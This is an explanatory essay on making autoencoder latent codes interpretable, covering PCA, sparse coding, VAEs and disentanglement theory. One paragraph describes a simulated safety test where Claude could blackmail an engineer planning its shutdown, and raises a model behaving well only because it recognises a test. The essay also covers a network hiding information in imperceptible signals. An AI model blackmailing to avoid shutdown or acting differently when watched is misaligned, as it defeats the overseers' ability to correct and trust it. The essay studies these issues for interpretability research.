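# Turning a black-box autoencoder into an explainable one

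## Autoencoders, reconstruction loss and what counts as explainable

An autoencoder consists of two functions, an encoder that compresses an input into a latent code and a decoder that rebuilds the input from that code alone. The set of all possible codes is the latent space. In most autoencoders, both functions are neural networks and the latent code is a short list of numbers. Engineers use autoencoders to compress data, remove noise and spot anomalies. Scientists use them to look for the few underlying quantities that account for a large set of measurements.

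Training needs no labels, because each input is also the correct answer. Write f for the encoder and g for the decoder. An input x then has the code f(x) and the rebuilt version g(f(x)). Training adjusts f and g together to lower the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between inputs and their rebuilt versions:

L = average over all inputs x of ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

The double bars and the outer exponent together mean the sum of the squared differences between matching entries in the two lists of numbers.

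Without some limit on the code, the loss is trivial to minimise. MIT's *Autoencoders* (2024), a chapter of lecture notes, points out that if the code has as many numbers as the input, the encoder and decoder can both pass their input through unchanged. The loss is then zero, but the autoencoder has learned nothing about the data. The usual remedy is a code with fewer numbers than the input, which forces the network to find a concise description (Šekrst and Geld, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). A sparse autoencoder instead uses a very wide code but allows only a few of its entries to be non-zero for any one input.

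However, a narrow code is not necessarily useful. A flexible enough encoder could give every training example a serial number, and the decoder could store the example that belongs to each number. The loss on the training data would then be zero, even though the code would be a single number that described nothing about the example.

### Scoring a reconstruction

A raw loss is hard to judge, since it depends on the units of the data and on how much the data vary in the first place. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) corrects for this by comparing the autoencoder with a system that ignores its input and always returns the mean:

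FVE = 1 − (reconstruction loss) ÷ (loss of always guessing the mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. A score of 0 is no better than the mean, and a negative score is worse than the mean.

Suppose the inputs are the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the code can only be "low" or "high". The encoder outputs "low" for 2 and 4 and "high" for 6 and 8. The decoder turns "low" into 3 and "high" into 7.

| Input | Code | Rebuilt | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean (5) |
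|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | low | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | low | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | high | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | high | 7 | 1 | 9 |

The reconstruction loss is the average of the fourth column, which is 1. Always guessing 5 would give a loss of 20 ÷ 4 = 5. The FVE is therefore 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, so a single word chosen from two possible words recovers four fifths of the variation.

### Autoencoding data and autoencoding activations

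Textbook autoencoders take data such as images as input. In the MIT notes, an autoencoder compresses pictures of handwritten digits into two numbers, and pictures of the same digit end up near one another in the latent space. An ideal code for such pictures might list the digit, its rotation and the thickness of the stroke, but according to the notes there is "no guarantee" that training will find this code. After training, a researcher can raise or lower one number in the code and watch how the decoded picture changes, hoping that the change matches a property people can name.

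The loss formula shows why autoencoders often fail to learn a meaningful code. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) states two aims, an output that matches the input and a code that is useful and meaningful, but only the first appears in the loss. Di Clemente, Scialpi and Bejger (2025), in *Explainable autoencoder for neutron star dense matter parameter estimation*, call this a key limitation of the standard design, which typically has no term that governs the structure or meaning of the latent space. The code affects the loss only through the decoder, so any change to the code that the decoder can undo leaves the loss unchanged. Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, write that people generally cannot interpret the code without explicit supervision.

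An autoencoder can also take its inputs from inside another neural network. A network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. An activation is the list at one layer and one position in the input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers by the company that makes the language model Claude, explains that Claude takes in words and produces words, and that activations are the long lists of numbers in between. Researchers train the autoencoder separately on a large collection of these activations, leaving the original network unchanged.

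This second use matters most for AI interpretability, because activations can carry information that never reaches the model's output. In one of Anthropic's simulated safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds material it could use to blackmail the engineer. If Claude recognises the scenario as a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act in real situations. Its activations might reveal that recognition even if its written reasoning doesn't mention it.

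Activations are also much harder to check than pictures. Anyone can look at a picture of a 7 and see whether the code describes it correctly. An activation is an opaque list of numbers to a human reader, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and nobody has a correct description to compare with. Researchers therefore rely on the reconstruction score because they can't check the description directly, so how much a good score proves matters far more for activations than for digits.

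### Three requirements in one word

"Explainable" is a loose term. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argued that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas, and *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) found that the word still had many meanings. For autoencoders, it helps to separate three requirements: that a person can read the code, that the code is identifiable, and that it is true.

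Readability is the most obvious of them. Wetzel and colleagues define interpretation as translating what a machine has learned into a language humans understand, and they allow that understanding varies with the reader. Most people can read English words. An astrophysicist can read the code that Di Clemente and colleagues designed, which consists of a neutron star's mass, radius and tidal deformability (how easily a companion's gravity distorts it).

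A code is identifiable if the data and the objective determine it, up to trivial changes such as reordering, so that retraining gives the same code. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines this precisely for sparse autoencoders. A model is nearly identifiable if two independent training runs with unlimited data yield approximately the same codes and dictionary (the set of directions that the decoder adds together), after matching their order and signs. The paper calls this a "bare minimum" requirement. If two runs produce conflicting sets of concepts for the same data, they cannot both be right. However, the definition does not require codes to be meaningful, so a code could recur in every run and still be impossible for anyone to interpret.

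The remaining requirement is that what a reader takes the code to mean is true of the input, or of the model that produced the input. For activations, these can differ. The statement "the user is a nurse" may be true of the conversation but have no bearing on what the model does next. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws a corresponding distinction for explanations of language software in general. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. In the paper's example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off with a plausible but unfaithful explanation than with none.

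Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone able to tell whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, reports that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation can be completely faithful, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information by definition. They would rather grade faithfulness on a scale than pass or fail it, which seems right for a latent code, since a code that leaves out part of its input cannot fully describe it.

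### Meeting one requirement and failing another

The code made of "low" and "high" shows that a code can meet some of the requirements and fail others. If we swap the two words, so that the encoder outputs "high" for 2 and 4 and the decoder turns "high" into 3, every rebuilt number stays the same and the FVE is still 0.8. The code is just as readable, and even the grouping is identifiable, since no other way of dividing the four numbers in two gives so low a loss. But a person who reads the code now believes that 2 is a high number. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves more generally that no reconstruction score can certify what a reader learns from the code. Šekrst and Geld reach a similar conclusion by a philosophical argument. They argue that a successful reconstruction shows that the code has enough information to pick out the input, but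 that a description can pick something out while describing it wrongly.

Ordinary training has produced something close to this perverse encoder. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained an image-translation system called CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned a photograph into a map, and another turned the map back into a photograph. Part of the loss penalised differences between the original photograph and the rebuilt one, so the map served as a latent code. Another part penalised maps that did not look like real maps.

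The maps looked right, and the rebuilt photographs were nearly identical to the originals, even in details the maps didn't appear to show. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof was perfectly reproduced, although the map showed plain grey there. When Chu and colleagues amplified the local contrast of the maps, a faint, fine-grained signal appeared in areas that look solid to the eye. Adding fine-grained noise of only three brightness levels out of 256 changed the rebuilt photograph about as much as noise could. Smoother noise made little difference, even though the smooth content is what a person sees as the map. The decoder evidently depended on the faint signal for most of its information. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that an aerial photograph contains far more information than the flat colours of a map can hold, and the training objective required the decoder to reconstruct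 all of it.

Strictly speaking, the map is not false, because a real map would also leave out the dots. But the excellent reconstruction does not show that the visible map describes the photograph well.

Sparse autoencoders have the opposite mismatch, because people can read parts of the code but training does not reliably reproduce them. Researchers call each entry of such a code a feature and label it by looking at the inputs that make it non-zero. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) repeated the training on the same activations and changed only the random starting weights. For a code with 131,000 entries on one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, different runs shared only 30% of their features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders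 on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. The two percentages come from different models and from codes of very different widths, so the gap between them means little. Both are well short of full agreement, so a feature with a clear label may still disappear when the autoencoder is retrained.

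A code that copies its input is complete and accurate, but when the input is a set of activations, the code is the same list of numbers that nobody could read.

### Routes from an opaque code to an explainable one

Researchers have approached the problem in three ways. The first is to constrain the code during training. Di Clemente and colleagues do this by adding terms to the loss that pull the code towards a star's known mass, radius and tidal deformability. The second is to replace the encoder or the decoder with a function that people already understand. *Neural Scene De-rendering* (2017) uses a graphics engine as the decoder, which accepts only an interpretable description of a scene. The third is to leave a trained model frozen and translate its code. *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) uses a reversible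 network to convert the code into meaningful concepts and back without loss.

Each route has a different weakness. A graphics engine gives its input a meaning that training cannot change, but someone has to write the engine, and none exists for the activations of a language model. Extra loss terms work when someone already knows what the code should contain. Translation leaves the original model unchanged, but the translator is usually another trained network whose output also needs checking.

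Many methods combine routes. A sparse autoencoder trained on a language model's activations leaves the model frozen and limits its own code to a few non-zero entries. A natural language autoencoder uses English text as the code, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that its reconstruction objective does not require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation.

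## Linear autoencoders and sparse coding, 1988 to the 2000s

A short proof explains why good reconstruction cannot settle what a latent code means. Start with any encoder f and decoder g. Choose an invertible map T on the latent space, which is any change to the codes that another map, T⁻¹, reverses exactly. T might swap two entries, double one of them or rotate the whole space. Then build a new autoencoder from the old one:

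1. The new encoder runs the old encoder and applies T, so the code of x becomes T(f(x)).
2. The new decoder applies T⁻¹ and runs the old decoder, so it turns a code z into g(T⁻¹(z)).
3. Together they return g(T⁻¹(T(f(x)))). T⁻¹ cancels T, which leaves g(f(x)).

Both autoencoders give the same output for every input, including inputs outside the training data. Any score that depends only on inputs and outputs, including the reconstruction loss and the FVE, is therefore the same for both, and more data doesn't change this. Swapping "low" and "high" in the four-number example was a simple case of T.

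The proof requires only that the network can compute the altered encoder and decoder. For a network that only multiplies by matrices, T can be any invertible matrix. For a flexible neural network, T can also be nonlinear, so there are far more equivalent codes. To rule out these alternatives, one can restrict the functions the network can compute or add a loss term that depends on the code, though a 2019 theorem shows that the usual extra term in variational autoencoders is not enough.

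### What a linear autoencoder learns

The simplest autoencoder is linear. Its encoder multiplies the input by one matrix, and its decoder multiplies the resulting code by another. In 1988, when autoencoders were usually called "auto-associative multilayer perceptrons", Hervé Bourlard and Yves Kamp worked out what the linear version learns. Baldi and Hornik (1989) then described its whole loss surface in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*.

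The answer involves principal component analysis (PCA), a much older statistical method. PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. These are the principal directions, and an input's coordinates along them are its principal components.

Baldi and Hornik proved that the best linear code with p numbers keeps exactly the subspace spanned by the first p principal directions. The loss is then the sum of the variances along the remaining principal directions. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle point, so there are no worse local minima for training to get stuck in. However, the encoder and decoder matrices are never unique. If A is the decoder, B the encoder and C any invertible matrix, then AB = (AC)(C⁻¹B), so replacing A with AC and B with C⁻¹B can change the code without changing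 the reconstruction.

Baldi and Hornik expected ordinary training to produce a "random"-looking C. They thought this explained why earlier researchers had missed the connection with PCA, and why trained networks seemed to divide the work evenly among the entries of the code.

An autoencoder with a linear decoder cannot reconstruct its data better than PCA, even if its encoder is nonlinear. *Autoencoders reloaded* (Bourlard and Kabil, 2022) restates the reason from 1988. A linear decoder with p inputs can only produce weighted sums of p fixed directions, and PCA already gives the best reconstruction of that kind. Bourlard and Kamp had checked this on 60 speech vectors of 16 numbers each, with a five-number code. Training from the PCA solution could not reduce the error any further, and training from random weights stopped at a worse solution every time.

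### Rotating a code by 45 degrees

Suppose each input records three unrelated quantities, each with a mean of zero: size (variance 4), brightness (variance 1) and sensor noise (variance 0.01). The best two-number linear code drops the noise, so the loss is 0.01. Always guessing the mean would give a loss of 5.01, so the FVE is about 0.998.

One such code lists size and brightness. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives another code, and the decoder can rotate it back before rebuilding the input.

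| | Original code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| First number | size | (size − brightness) ÷ √2 |
| Second number | brightness | (size + brightness) ÷ √2 |
| Variances of the two numbers | 4 and 1 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Code for the input (2, 1, 0.1) | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) |
| Rebuilt input | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Reconstruction loss | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A person can easily read the original code. In the rotated code, raising the first number by 1 makes the object both larger and dimmer, and neither number measures a property a person would name. The two numbers in the rotated code also have equal variance, consistent with the even spread that Baldi and Hornik described.

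Training on reconstruction does determine the plane that contains size and brightness. It leaves the choice of axes within that plane open.

### Penalties that restore the axes

Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, investigated how an earlier paper had recovered the individual principal directions from a trained linear autoencoder, which should have been impossible. They read that paper's code and found that training had included L2 regularization, a routine penalty on the sum of the squared weights of the encoder and decoder.

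The penalty rules out stretching. If an encoder weight and a decoder weight are both 1, their squares add up to 2. Doubling the code changes the weights to 2 and 0.5, which raises the sum to 4.25. A rotation leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so switching to the 45-degree code above adds no penalty. Kunin and colleagues proved that, in general, the penalty narrows the possible transformations of the code from all invertible matrices to rotations and reflections.

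The earlier paper could find the principal directions because the penalty also shrinks the reconstruction, and shrinks it more along low-variance directions. With a penalty strength of 0.1 in the example, the decoder returns 97.5% of the true size but only 90% of the true brightness. This difference distinguishes the two directions, so a standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, can extract them from the decoder. The entries of the code remain mixed, so the researcher still has to translate them after training.

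Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, aligned the individual entries of the code with the principal components by giving each entry a different penalty. The total loss is then lowest when the entry with the smallest penalty holds the direction with the most variance, the next entry holds the next direction, and so on. They proved that this solution is unique apart from signs. They proved the same for a version of nested dropout, a method that deletes all the entries after a randomly chosen position, so that the early entries have to carry the most information.

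Bao and colleagues put "eventually" in their title because training found the right subspace quickly but then rotated the code very slowly towards the right axes, and the problem got worse as the code grew longer. The slow phase barely changes the loss, so an engineer who stopped training when the reconstruction error levelled off would probably have a code that was still rotated. Bao and colleagues sped up this phase by adding a term to the weight updates that rotates the code directly.

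Even a code perfectly aligned with the principal directions may not contain the factors that produced the data. Principal directions are always at right angles, so if two independent causes push the measurements in directions 60 degrees apart, at most one can lie along a principal direction. And if two principal directions have equal variance, PCA has no preferred axes in the plane they span. Regularization can make a linear code identifiable, but its entries are only as meaningful as the principal components.

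### Sparse coding

Bruno Olshausen and David Field took a different approach in *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties* (1996). They assumed that each small patch of a photograph is a sum of a few patterns from a larger dictionary. In one common form, sparse coding minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions, z is the code and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum of absolute values is the L1 norm. Each direction has a fixed length, since otherwise the code could shrink while the dictionary grew. Classical sparse coding has no trained encoder: a search finds the best code for each input. The sparse autoencoders that researchers now apply to language models replace that search with a network that computes the code in one pass.

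Unlike the L2 penalty, the L1 norm changes under rotation. The code (1, 0) has an L1 norm of 1. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), with an L1 norm of 1.41, although the sum of squares is 1 in both cases. If an input contains only one factor, the mixed code therefore has a 41% higher L1 penalty.

This works only if the data are sparse. An input that contains both factors equally has the code (1, 1), with an L1 norm of 2, and a 45-degree rotation turns it into (0, 1.41), which has a lower norm. If most inputs were like this, the penalty would favour the wrong axes. The size and brightness example falls between these two cases. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the rotated code has an L1 norm about 5% higher on average, and if they also had equal variances, there would be no difference.

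Olshausen and Field applied sparse coding to photographs of nature and obtained small edge-like patterns, each with its own position and orientation. These resembled the patterns that excite simple cells in the visual cortex. PCA on similar image patches gives waves that extend over the whole patch. The sparse dictionary was easier to interpret, even though nothing in the method specified edges.

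To see when a sparse dictionary is unique, it helps to first ask when the code is unique for a known dictionary. Suppose two codes, each with at most k non-zero entries, rebuild the same input exactly. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries and rebuilds zero. If no set of 2k directions can cancel out, that difference must be zero, so the two codes are the same. This is what it means for the directions to be distinct enough, and the condition becomes harder to satisfy as k grows. For example, in a plane with three directions (right, up and diagonal), any code with one active entry is unique, but a code with two is not, because a diagonal step equals a step right plus a step up.

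Recovering the dictionary as well requires data that show its directions in many different combinations and amounts. If stripes and dots always appeared together in the same proportions, one "stripes and dots" direction would rebuild every image with fewer active entries than two separate directions. A sparse dictionary is unique, apart from order and sign, when each input uses few directions, the directions are distinct enough, and the inputs combine them in enough different ways.

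These conditions assume that a sparse dictionary produced the data without noise and that training finds the best solution. None of these assumptions is certain to hold for a language model's activations, and repeated training runs on them have produced different features.

### Packing information into one number

Rotation rearranges the information in a code without changing the number of entries. A nonlinear encoder can also store several quantities in one entry. For example, it can combine two numbers between 0 and 1 by interleaving their digits, so that 0.27 and 0.81 become 0.2871. The decoder recovers both numbers exactly by reading alternate digits. This encoder also works on new inputs, unlike one that gives each training example a serial number.

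The resulting code is almost useless to a reader because a tiny change in it can move the second quantity across almost its whole range. For example, 0.1999 decodes to 0.19 and 0.99, while 0.2000 decodes to 0.20 and 0.00.

Such jagged functions are hard for practical networks to learn, and limited precision restricts how many digits one entry can hold. But the loss does not discourage packing, and training can produce a version of it, as it did in the image-translation network that hid a photograph in the faint texture of a map. The number of entries in a code is therefore a poor measure of how much information the code contains.

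### High variance and useful information

Squared error also gives most weight to whatever varies most. Suppose that in the size and brightness example, the third quantity (variance 0.01) were a faint sign of disease instead of sensor noise. The best two-number code would discard it and still have an FVE of 0.998.

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, found that photographs have roughly this structure. They split the images of TinyImageNet, a collection of small labelled photographs, by principal directions and trained a classifier on the filtered images. It reached 45% accuracy on new images using only the top directions, which account for 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% using only the bottom directions, which account for 20%. Autoencoders also learned the top directions first and the bottom ones far more slowly,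 so they learned the details that help classification late in training.

Balestriero and LeCun's other experiment bears more directly on what can be inferred from reconstruction error. They trained pairs of autoencoders on Imagenette, which contains ten classes of photographs. One of each pair learned only to reconstruct the images, while the other also had to support a classifier that read its code. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. Rotating the code could not explain this whole range, because a linear classifier can undo a rotation. The codes differed in how much usable information about the class they contained, or at least in how accessible it was.

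Schneider and Vlachos (2022) found a related effect in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*. They trained a decoder to reconstruct images from a layer of an image classifier and compared its images with those from an ordinary autoencoder. The autoencoder's images were closer to the originals, but new classifiers learned better from the images decoded from the classifier's layer.

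The mismatch depends on the data and the training task. Balestriero and LeCun found that reconstruction and classification agree well for images without backgrounds. They also studied denoising, in which the encoder receives a damaged input and the decoder must restore the original. For linear models, they proved that adding ordinary Gaussian noise has no effect on how well the code supports classification. Hiding patches of the image can help, but the best patch size varies by dataset.

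In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025), Van Assel, Ibrahim, Balestriero and colleagues worked out when reconstruction is the better choice. The alternative, joint embedding, has no decoder. It trains an encoder to give similar codes to altered copies of the same image and different codes to different images. For linear models, they proved that reconstruction can work with less carefully chosen alterations than joint embedding when the irrelevant content has low variance, and that the reverse holds when the variance is high. Tests on corrupted photographs fitted the theory. As the corruption went from mild to severe, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for a masked autoencoder, against 10.5% and 12.4% for two joint-embedding methods, DINO and BYOL.

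Joint embedding still leaves the axes undetermined, though. In the same linear analysis, the best reconstruction code is determined only up to an invertible matrix, and the best joint-embedding code only up to a rotation.

Pixel reconstruction can still be a good way to learn. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Pixio, a masked autoencoder that researchers at Meta trained on two billion web images. With a single linear layer on top of the frozen encoder, Pixio's error in estimating distances in indoor scenes was 0.366, compared with 0.559 for DINOv3, a leading joint-embedding model with more parameters. Pixio also did better at reconstructing scenes in three dimensions and matched or beat DINOv3 at labelling image regions. These tasks depend on fine spatial detail, which a pixel loss rewards, so the result fits the variance argument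 more than it contradicts it.

The decoder also mattered. In the older design that Pixio modifies, the most useful features appeared as early as the 20th of the encoder's 32 blocks. Yang and colleagues suspect that the encoder's later blocks were doing part of the decoding because the decoder was too small. A deeper decoder gave a substantial improvement. A code's content can therefore depend on the decoder's capacity as well as on the data.

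### Different codes for the same galaxy

Astronomers encountered the problem of equivalent codes in an autoencoder for galaxy spectra, which record the brightness of a galaxy's light at thousands of wavelengths. The expansion of the universe stretches this light, an effect called redshift, so the same kind of galaxy looks different at different distances. In the decoder from *Interpretable Encoding of Galaxy Spectra* (Liang, Melchior and Lu, 2022), a network first turns the code into the spectrum as it would appear without redshift, and a fixed calculation then stretches it. The code therefore doesn't need to contain the redshift, and a galaxy should keep the same code at any distance.

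In *Autoencoding Galaxy Spectra II*, Liang, Melchior and colleagues (2023) trained an autoencoder with a six-number code on about 500,000 spectra from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. They then artificially changed each spectrum's redshift and encoded it again. A galaxy's code changed with its redshift, and the average distance between its two codes was 65.4% of the distance between the codes of two random galaxies. The decoder could produce nearly identical spectra from quite different codes, and the loss did not penalise this.

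Their remedy was a similarity loss, which compares pairs of galaxies. For each pair it computes

S = (average squared difference between the codes) − (average squared difference between the spectra without redshift)

with the spectra weighted by how precisely the survey measured them. The penalty for the pair is σ(k₁S − k₀) + σ(−k₁S − k₀), where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and k₀ and k₁ are constants that set the shape of the penalty. The sum is lowest when S is zero and increases in both directions. Similar spectra with distant codes raise it, and so do different spectra with nearby codes. A further term, the consistency loss, penalises the distance between the codes of a galaxy and its redshifted copy. Used alone, it would push every code to the same point.

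| Training objective | Reconstruction loss | Code distance to redshifted copy, relative to random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.387 | 65.4% |
| With similarity loss | 0.388 | 39.2% |
| With similarity and consistency losses | 0.389 | 3.9% |

The code changed a lot, but the reconstruction loss hardly moved. In the earlier two-number version, the average distance to the redshifted copy fell from 2.496 to 0.007, while the reconstruction loss improved slightly, from 0.476 to 0.470. The similarity loss alone worked mainly by spreading different galaxies apart. In the six-number version, the distance to the redshifted copy rose from 0.353 to 0.483, but the distance between random galaxies more than doubled.

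After training with all three terms, nearby codes belonged to physically similar galaxies. A two-dimensional map of the codes showed clear trends in star formation, stellar mass and dust, although training had used none of these as labels. Stellar mass also appears to rise with redshift across the map because the survey could detect only the most massive galaxies at great distances.

Liang and colleagues call the resulting code directly interpretable, but that describes its neighbourhoods better than its individual numbers. Both extra terms depend on the code only through distances, which rotation preserves. A rotated version of the six numbers would score exactly the same, so there is no reason to expect any one of them to measure star formation or dust.

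Magri and Doan (2022), in *On interpretability and proper latent decomposition of autoencoders*, leave the latent code unchanged but measure it differently. They treat its entries as coordinates on the curved surface formed by the decoder's outputs. Lengths along this surface don't depend on which coordinates the encoder uses, so they can define principal directions on the surface itself. They developed the method for turbulent flows but demonstrated it only on random points on a sphere.

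## Disentangled autoencoders and the theorem of 2019

A code is disentangled if each of its entries follows one independent factor of variation in the data. For pictures of a block, one entry might track only the block's size and another only its brightness. In the 2010s many researchers hoped to get such codes from unlabelled images by changing the loss of the variational autoencoder. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018, published at a conference in 2019), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that no method can do this for all data. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the existing methods were unreliable even on simple images.

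### Variational autoencoders

The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) outputs a distribution over codes instead of a single code. It gives a mean μ and a variance σ² for each entry of the code. During training, the VAE draws each entry at random from the bell curve with that mean and variance, and the decoder must rebuild the input from the drawn code. This makes it harder for a flexible encoder to pack two quantities into the digits of one number, because a little noise destroys the later digits.

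If the loss were reconstruction error alone, training would shrink the variances to zero and the noise would vanish. The VAE therefore adds a second term, which compares each bell curve with a fixed distribution called the prior. The usual prior gives every entry a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and makes the entries independent. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For these bell curves it is

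KL = ½ × sum over entries of (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

An entry with mean 0 and variance 1 for every input adds nothing to the loss, but it gives the decoder no information. An entry with mean 1 and variance 0.01 is precise but adds 2.3 to the loss. Training keeps an entry precise only if doing so lowers the reconstruction error enough to offset this increase.

In 2017 Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE, which multiplies the second term by a constant:

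loss = reconstruction loss + β × KL

Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary VAE. A larger β pushes the codes harder towards the prior, whose entries are independent. Researchers hoped that independent entries would match independent factors.

A larger β makes the reconstruction worse. In the earlier example, the inputs record size (variance 4), brightness (variance 1) and sensor noise (variance 0.01). If the encoder and decoder are linear and the reconstruction term is half the squared error, one can work out the best solution exactly. The code drops any direction whose variance is below β and keeps those above it, which the decoder rebuilds with an average squared error of β each. With β at 0.5, the code holds size and brightness, and the FVE is 0.80. With β at 2, it holds only size, and the FVE is 0.40.

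Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, traced this trade-off to two parts of the KL term. Averaged over the data, the term equals the information the code carries about the input plus the divergence between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. Raising β penalises both, but only the divergence concerns independence. Penalising the information term removes information about the input from the code.

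Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the second quantity again. One part compares each entry's own distribution with the prior. The other is the total correlation, which is zero when the entries are independent and grows as they become more dependent. Their β-TCVAE and Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE both put the extra penalty on total correlation alone, but estimate it differently. FactorVAE shuffles each entry among the codes in a batch, which destroys dependence between entries, and trains a classifier to tell real codes from shuffled ones. β-TCVAE estimates total correlation directly from the batch, without an extra network.

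The narrower penalty improved disentanglement. On dSprites, a collection of 737,280 small computer-generated images of simple shapes, FactorVAE scored about 0.82 on Kim and Mnih's measure, against 0.73 for the β-VAE at a similar reconstruction error. Kim and Mnih note that low total correlation is necessary for disentanglement but not sufficient, since a code of pure noise also has a total correlation of zero.

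### Principal directions by accident

The prior cannot explain why these models disentangle anything. A cloud of independent standard bell curves is round, so it looks the same after any rotation, and a rotated code fits it equally well. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) traced the disentangling to the independent noise that VAE encoders add to each entry of the code, a computational shortcut they assume was chosen mainly for convenience. Unlike the prior, this noise favors some rotations of the code over others.

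The size and brightness example shows why. If both entries of the code have variance 1, the decoder multiplies the first by 2 to recover size and the second by 1 to recover brightness. Noise with variance a in the first entry adds 4a to the squared error, and noise with variance b in the second adds b. The KL term roughly fixes the product of a and b, which we take to be 1. The total is then lowest, at 4, when a is 0.5 and b is 2, so the entry with the larger effect on the output gets less noise. After a 45-degree rotation, both entries affect the output equally and the total is 2.5a + 2.5b, which cannot go below 5. In an example from Rolínek and colleagues, the same rotation raises the error from 24.5 to 52.4.

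They proved that, under a simplified version of the loss, the noise term is lowest when small changes to different entries move the decoder's output in perpendicular directions, so a VAE behaves locally like PCA. To check this, they trained a β-VAE whose noise could be correlated between entries. On dSprites, it scored 0.12 for disentanglement on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for the standard β-VAE and 0.09 for a plain autoencoder.

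Like PCA, the noise term has no preferred axes when size and brightness have equal variances.

### Scoring a code against known factors

The usual scores require data whose true factors are known, which is why the field relies on computer-generated images. The mutual information gap (MIG), from Chen and colleagues, uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor, one finds the two entries of the code that share the most information with it:

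MIG = average over factors of (highest information − second highest) ÷ (entropy of the factor)

The entropy is the total uncertainty about the factor, so each gap lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a dataset contains four equally common images. Their shape is a circle (0) or a square (1), and their colour is dark (0) or light (1). Each factor has an entropy of 1 bit.

| Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Bits about shape (entries 1, 2) | Bits about colour (entries 1, 2) | MIG |
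|---|---|---|---|---|
| shape | colour | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| shape | shape + colour | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| shape − colour | shape + colour | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 × shape + colour | always 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |

The third code is the first one rotated by 45 degrees (and stretched), and it scores 0 instead of 1. Chen and colleagues used a gap instead of the highest value alone so that the score would penalise both rotation and storing a factor twice.

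In the last row, MIG is perfect even though the code is not disentangled at all, because its first entry packs both factors into one number. DCI Disentanglement, another common score, is based on whether each entry is useful for predicting only one factor, and it is 0 for this code. Other scores have had flaws too. Kim and Mnih trained a β-VAE that did not encode the orientation of shapes at all, yet it still got 100% on the metric introduced with the original β-VAE.

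Leeb and colleagues object more broadly that existing scores test the encoder and ignore the decoder. An entry might correlate with brightness in the data, yet changing that entry and decoding the result might have no effect on brightness.

### Rotating a Gaussian

The theorem concerns data produced by two or more independent factors. Locatello and colleagues proved that, for any such factors, infinitely many invertible maps mix them completely and leave their joint distribution unchanged. "Completely" means that changing any one of the original factors changes every new one, at almost every point.

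The construction turns the factors into a round Gaussian cloud and rotates it:

1. Replace each factor by its rank, the fraction of cases that fall below it. Every factor is now spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each rank to the matching value on a standard bell curve. The factors now form a round cloud.
3. Rotate the cloud so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones. The cloud's distribution does not change.
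4. Reverse step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distribution.

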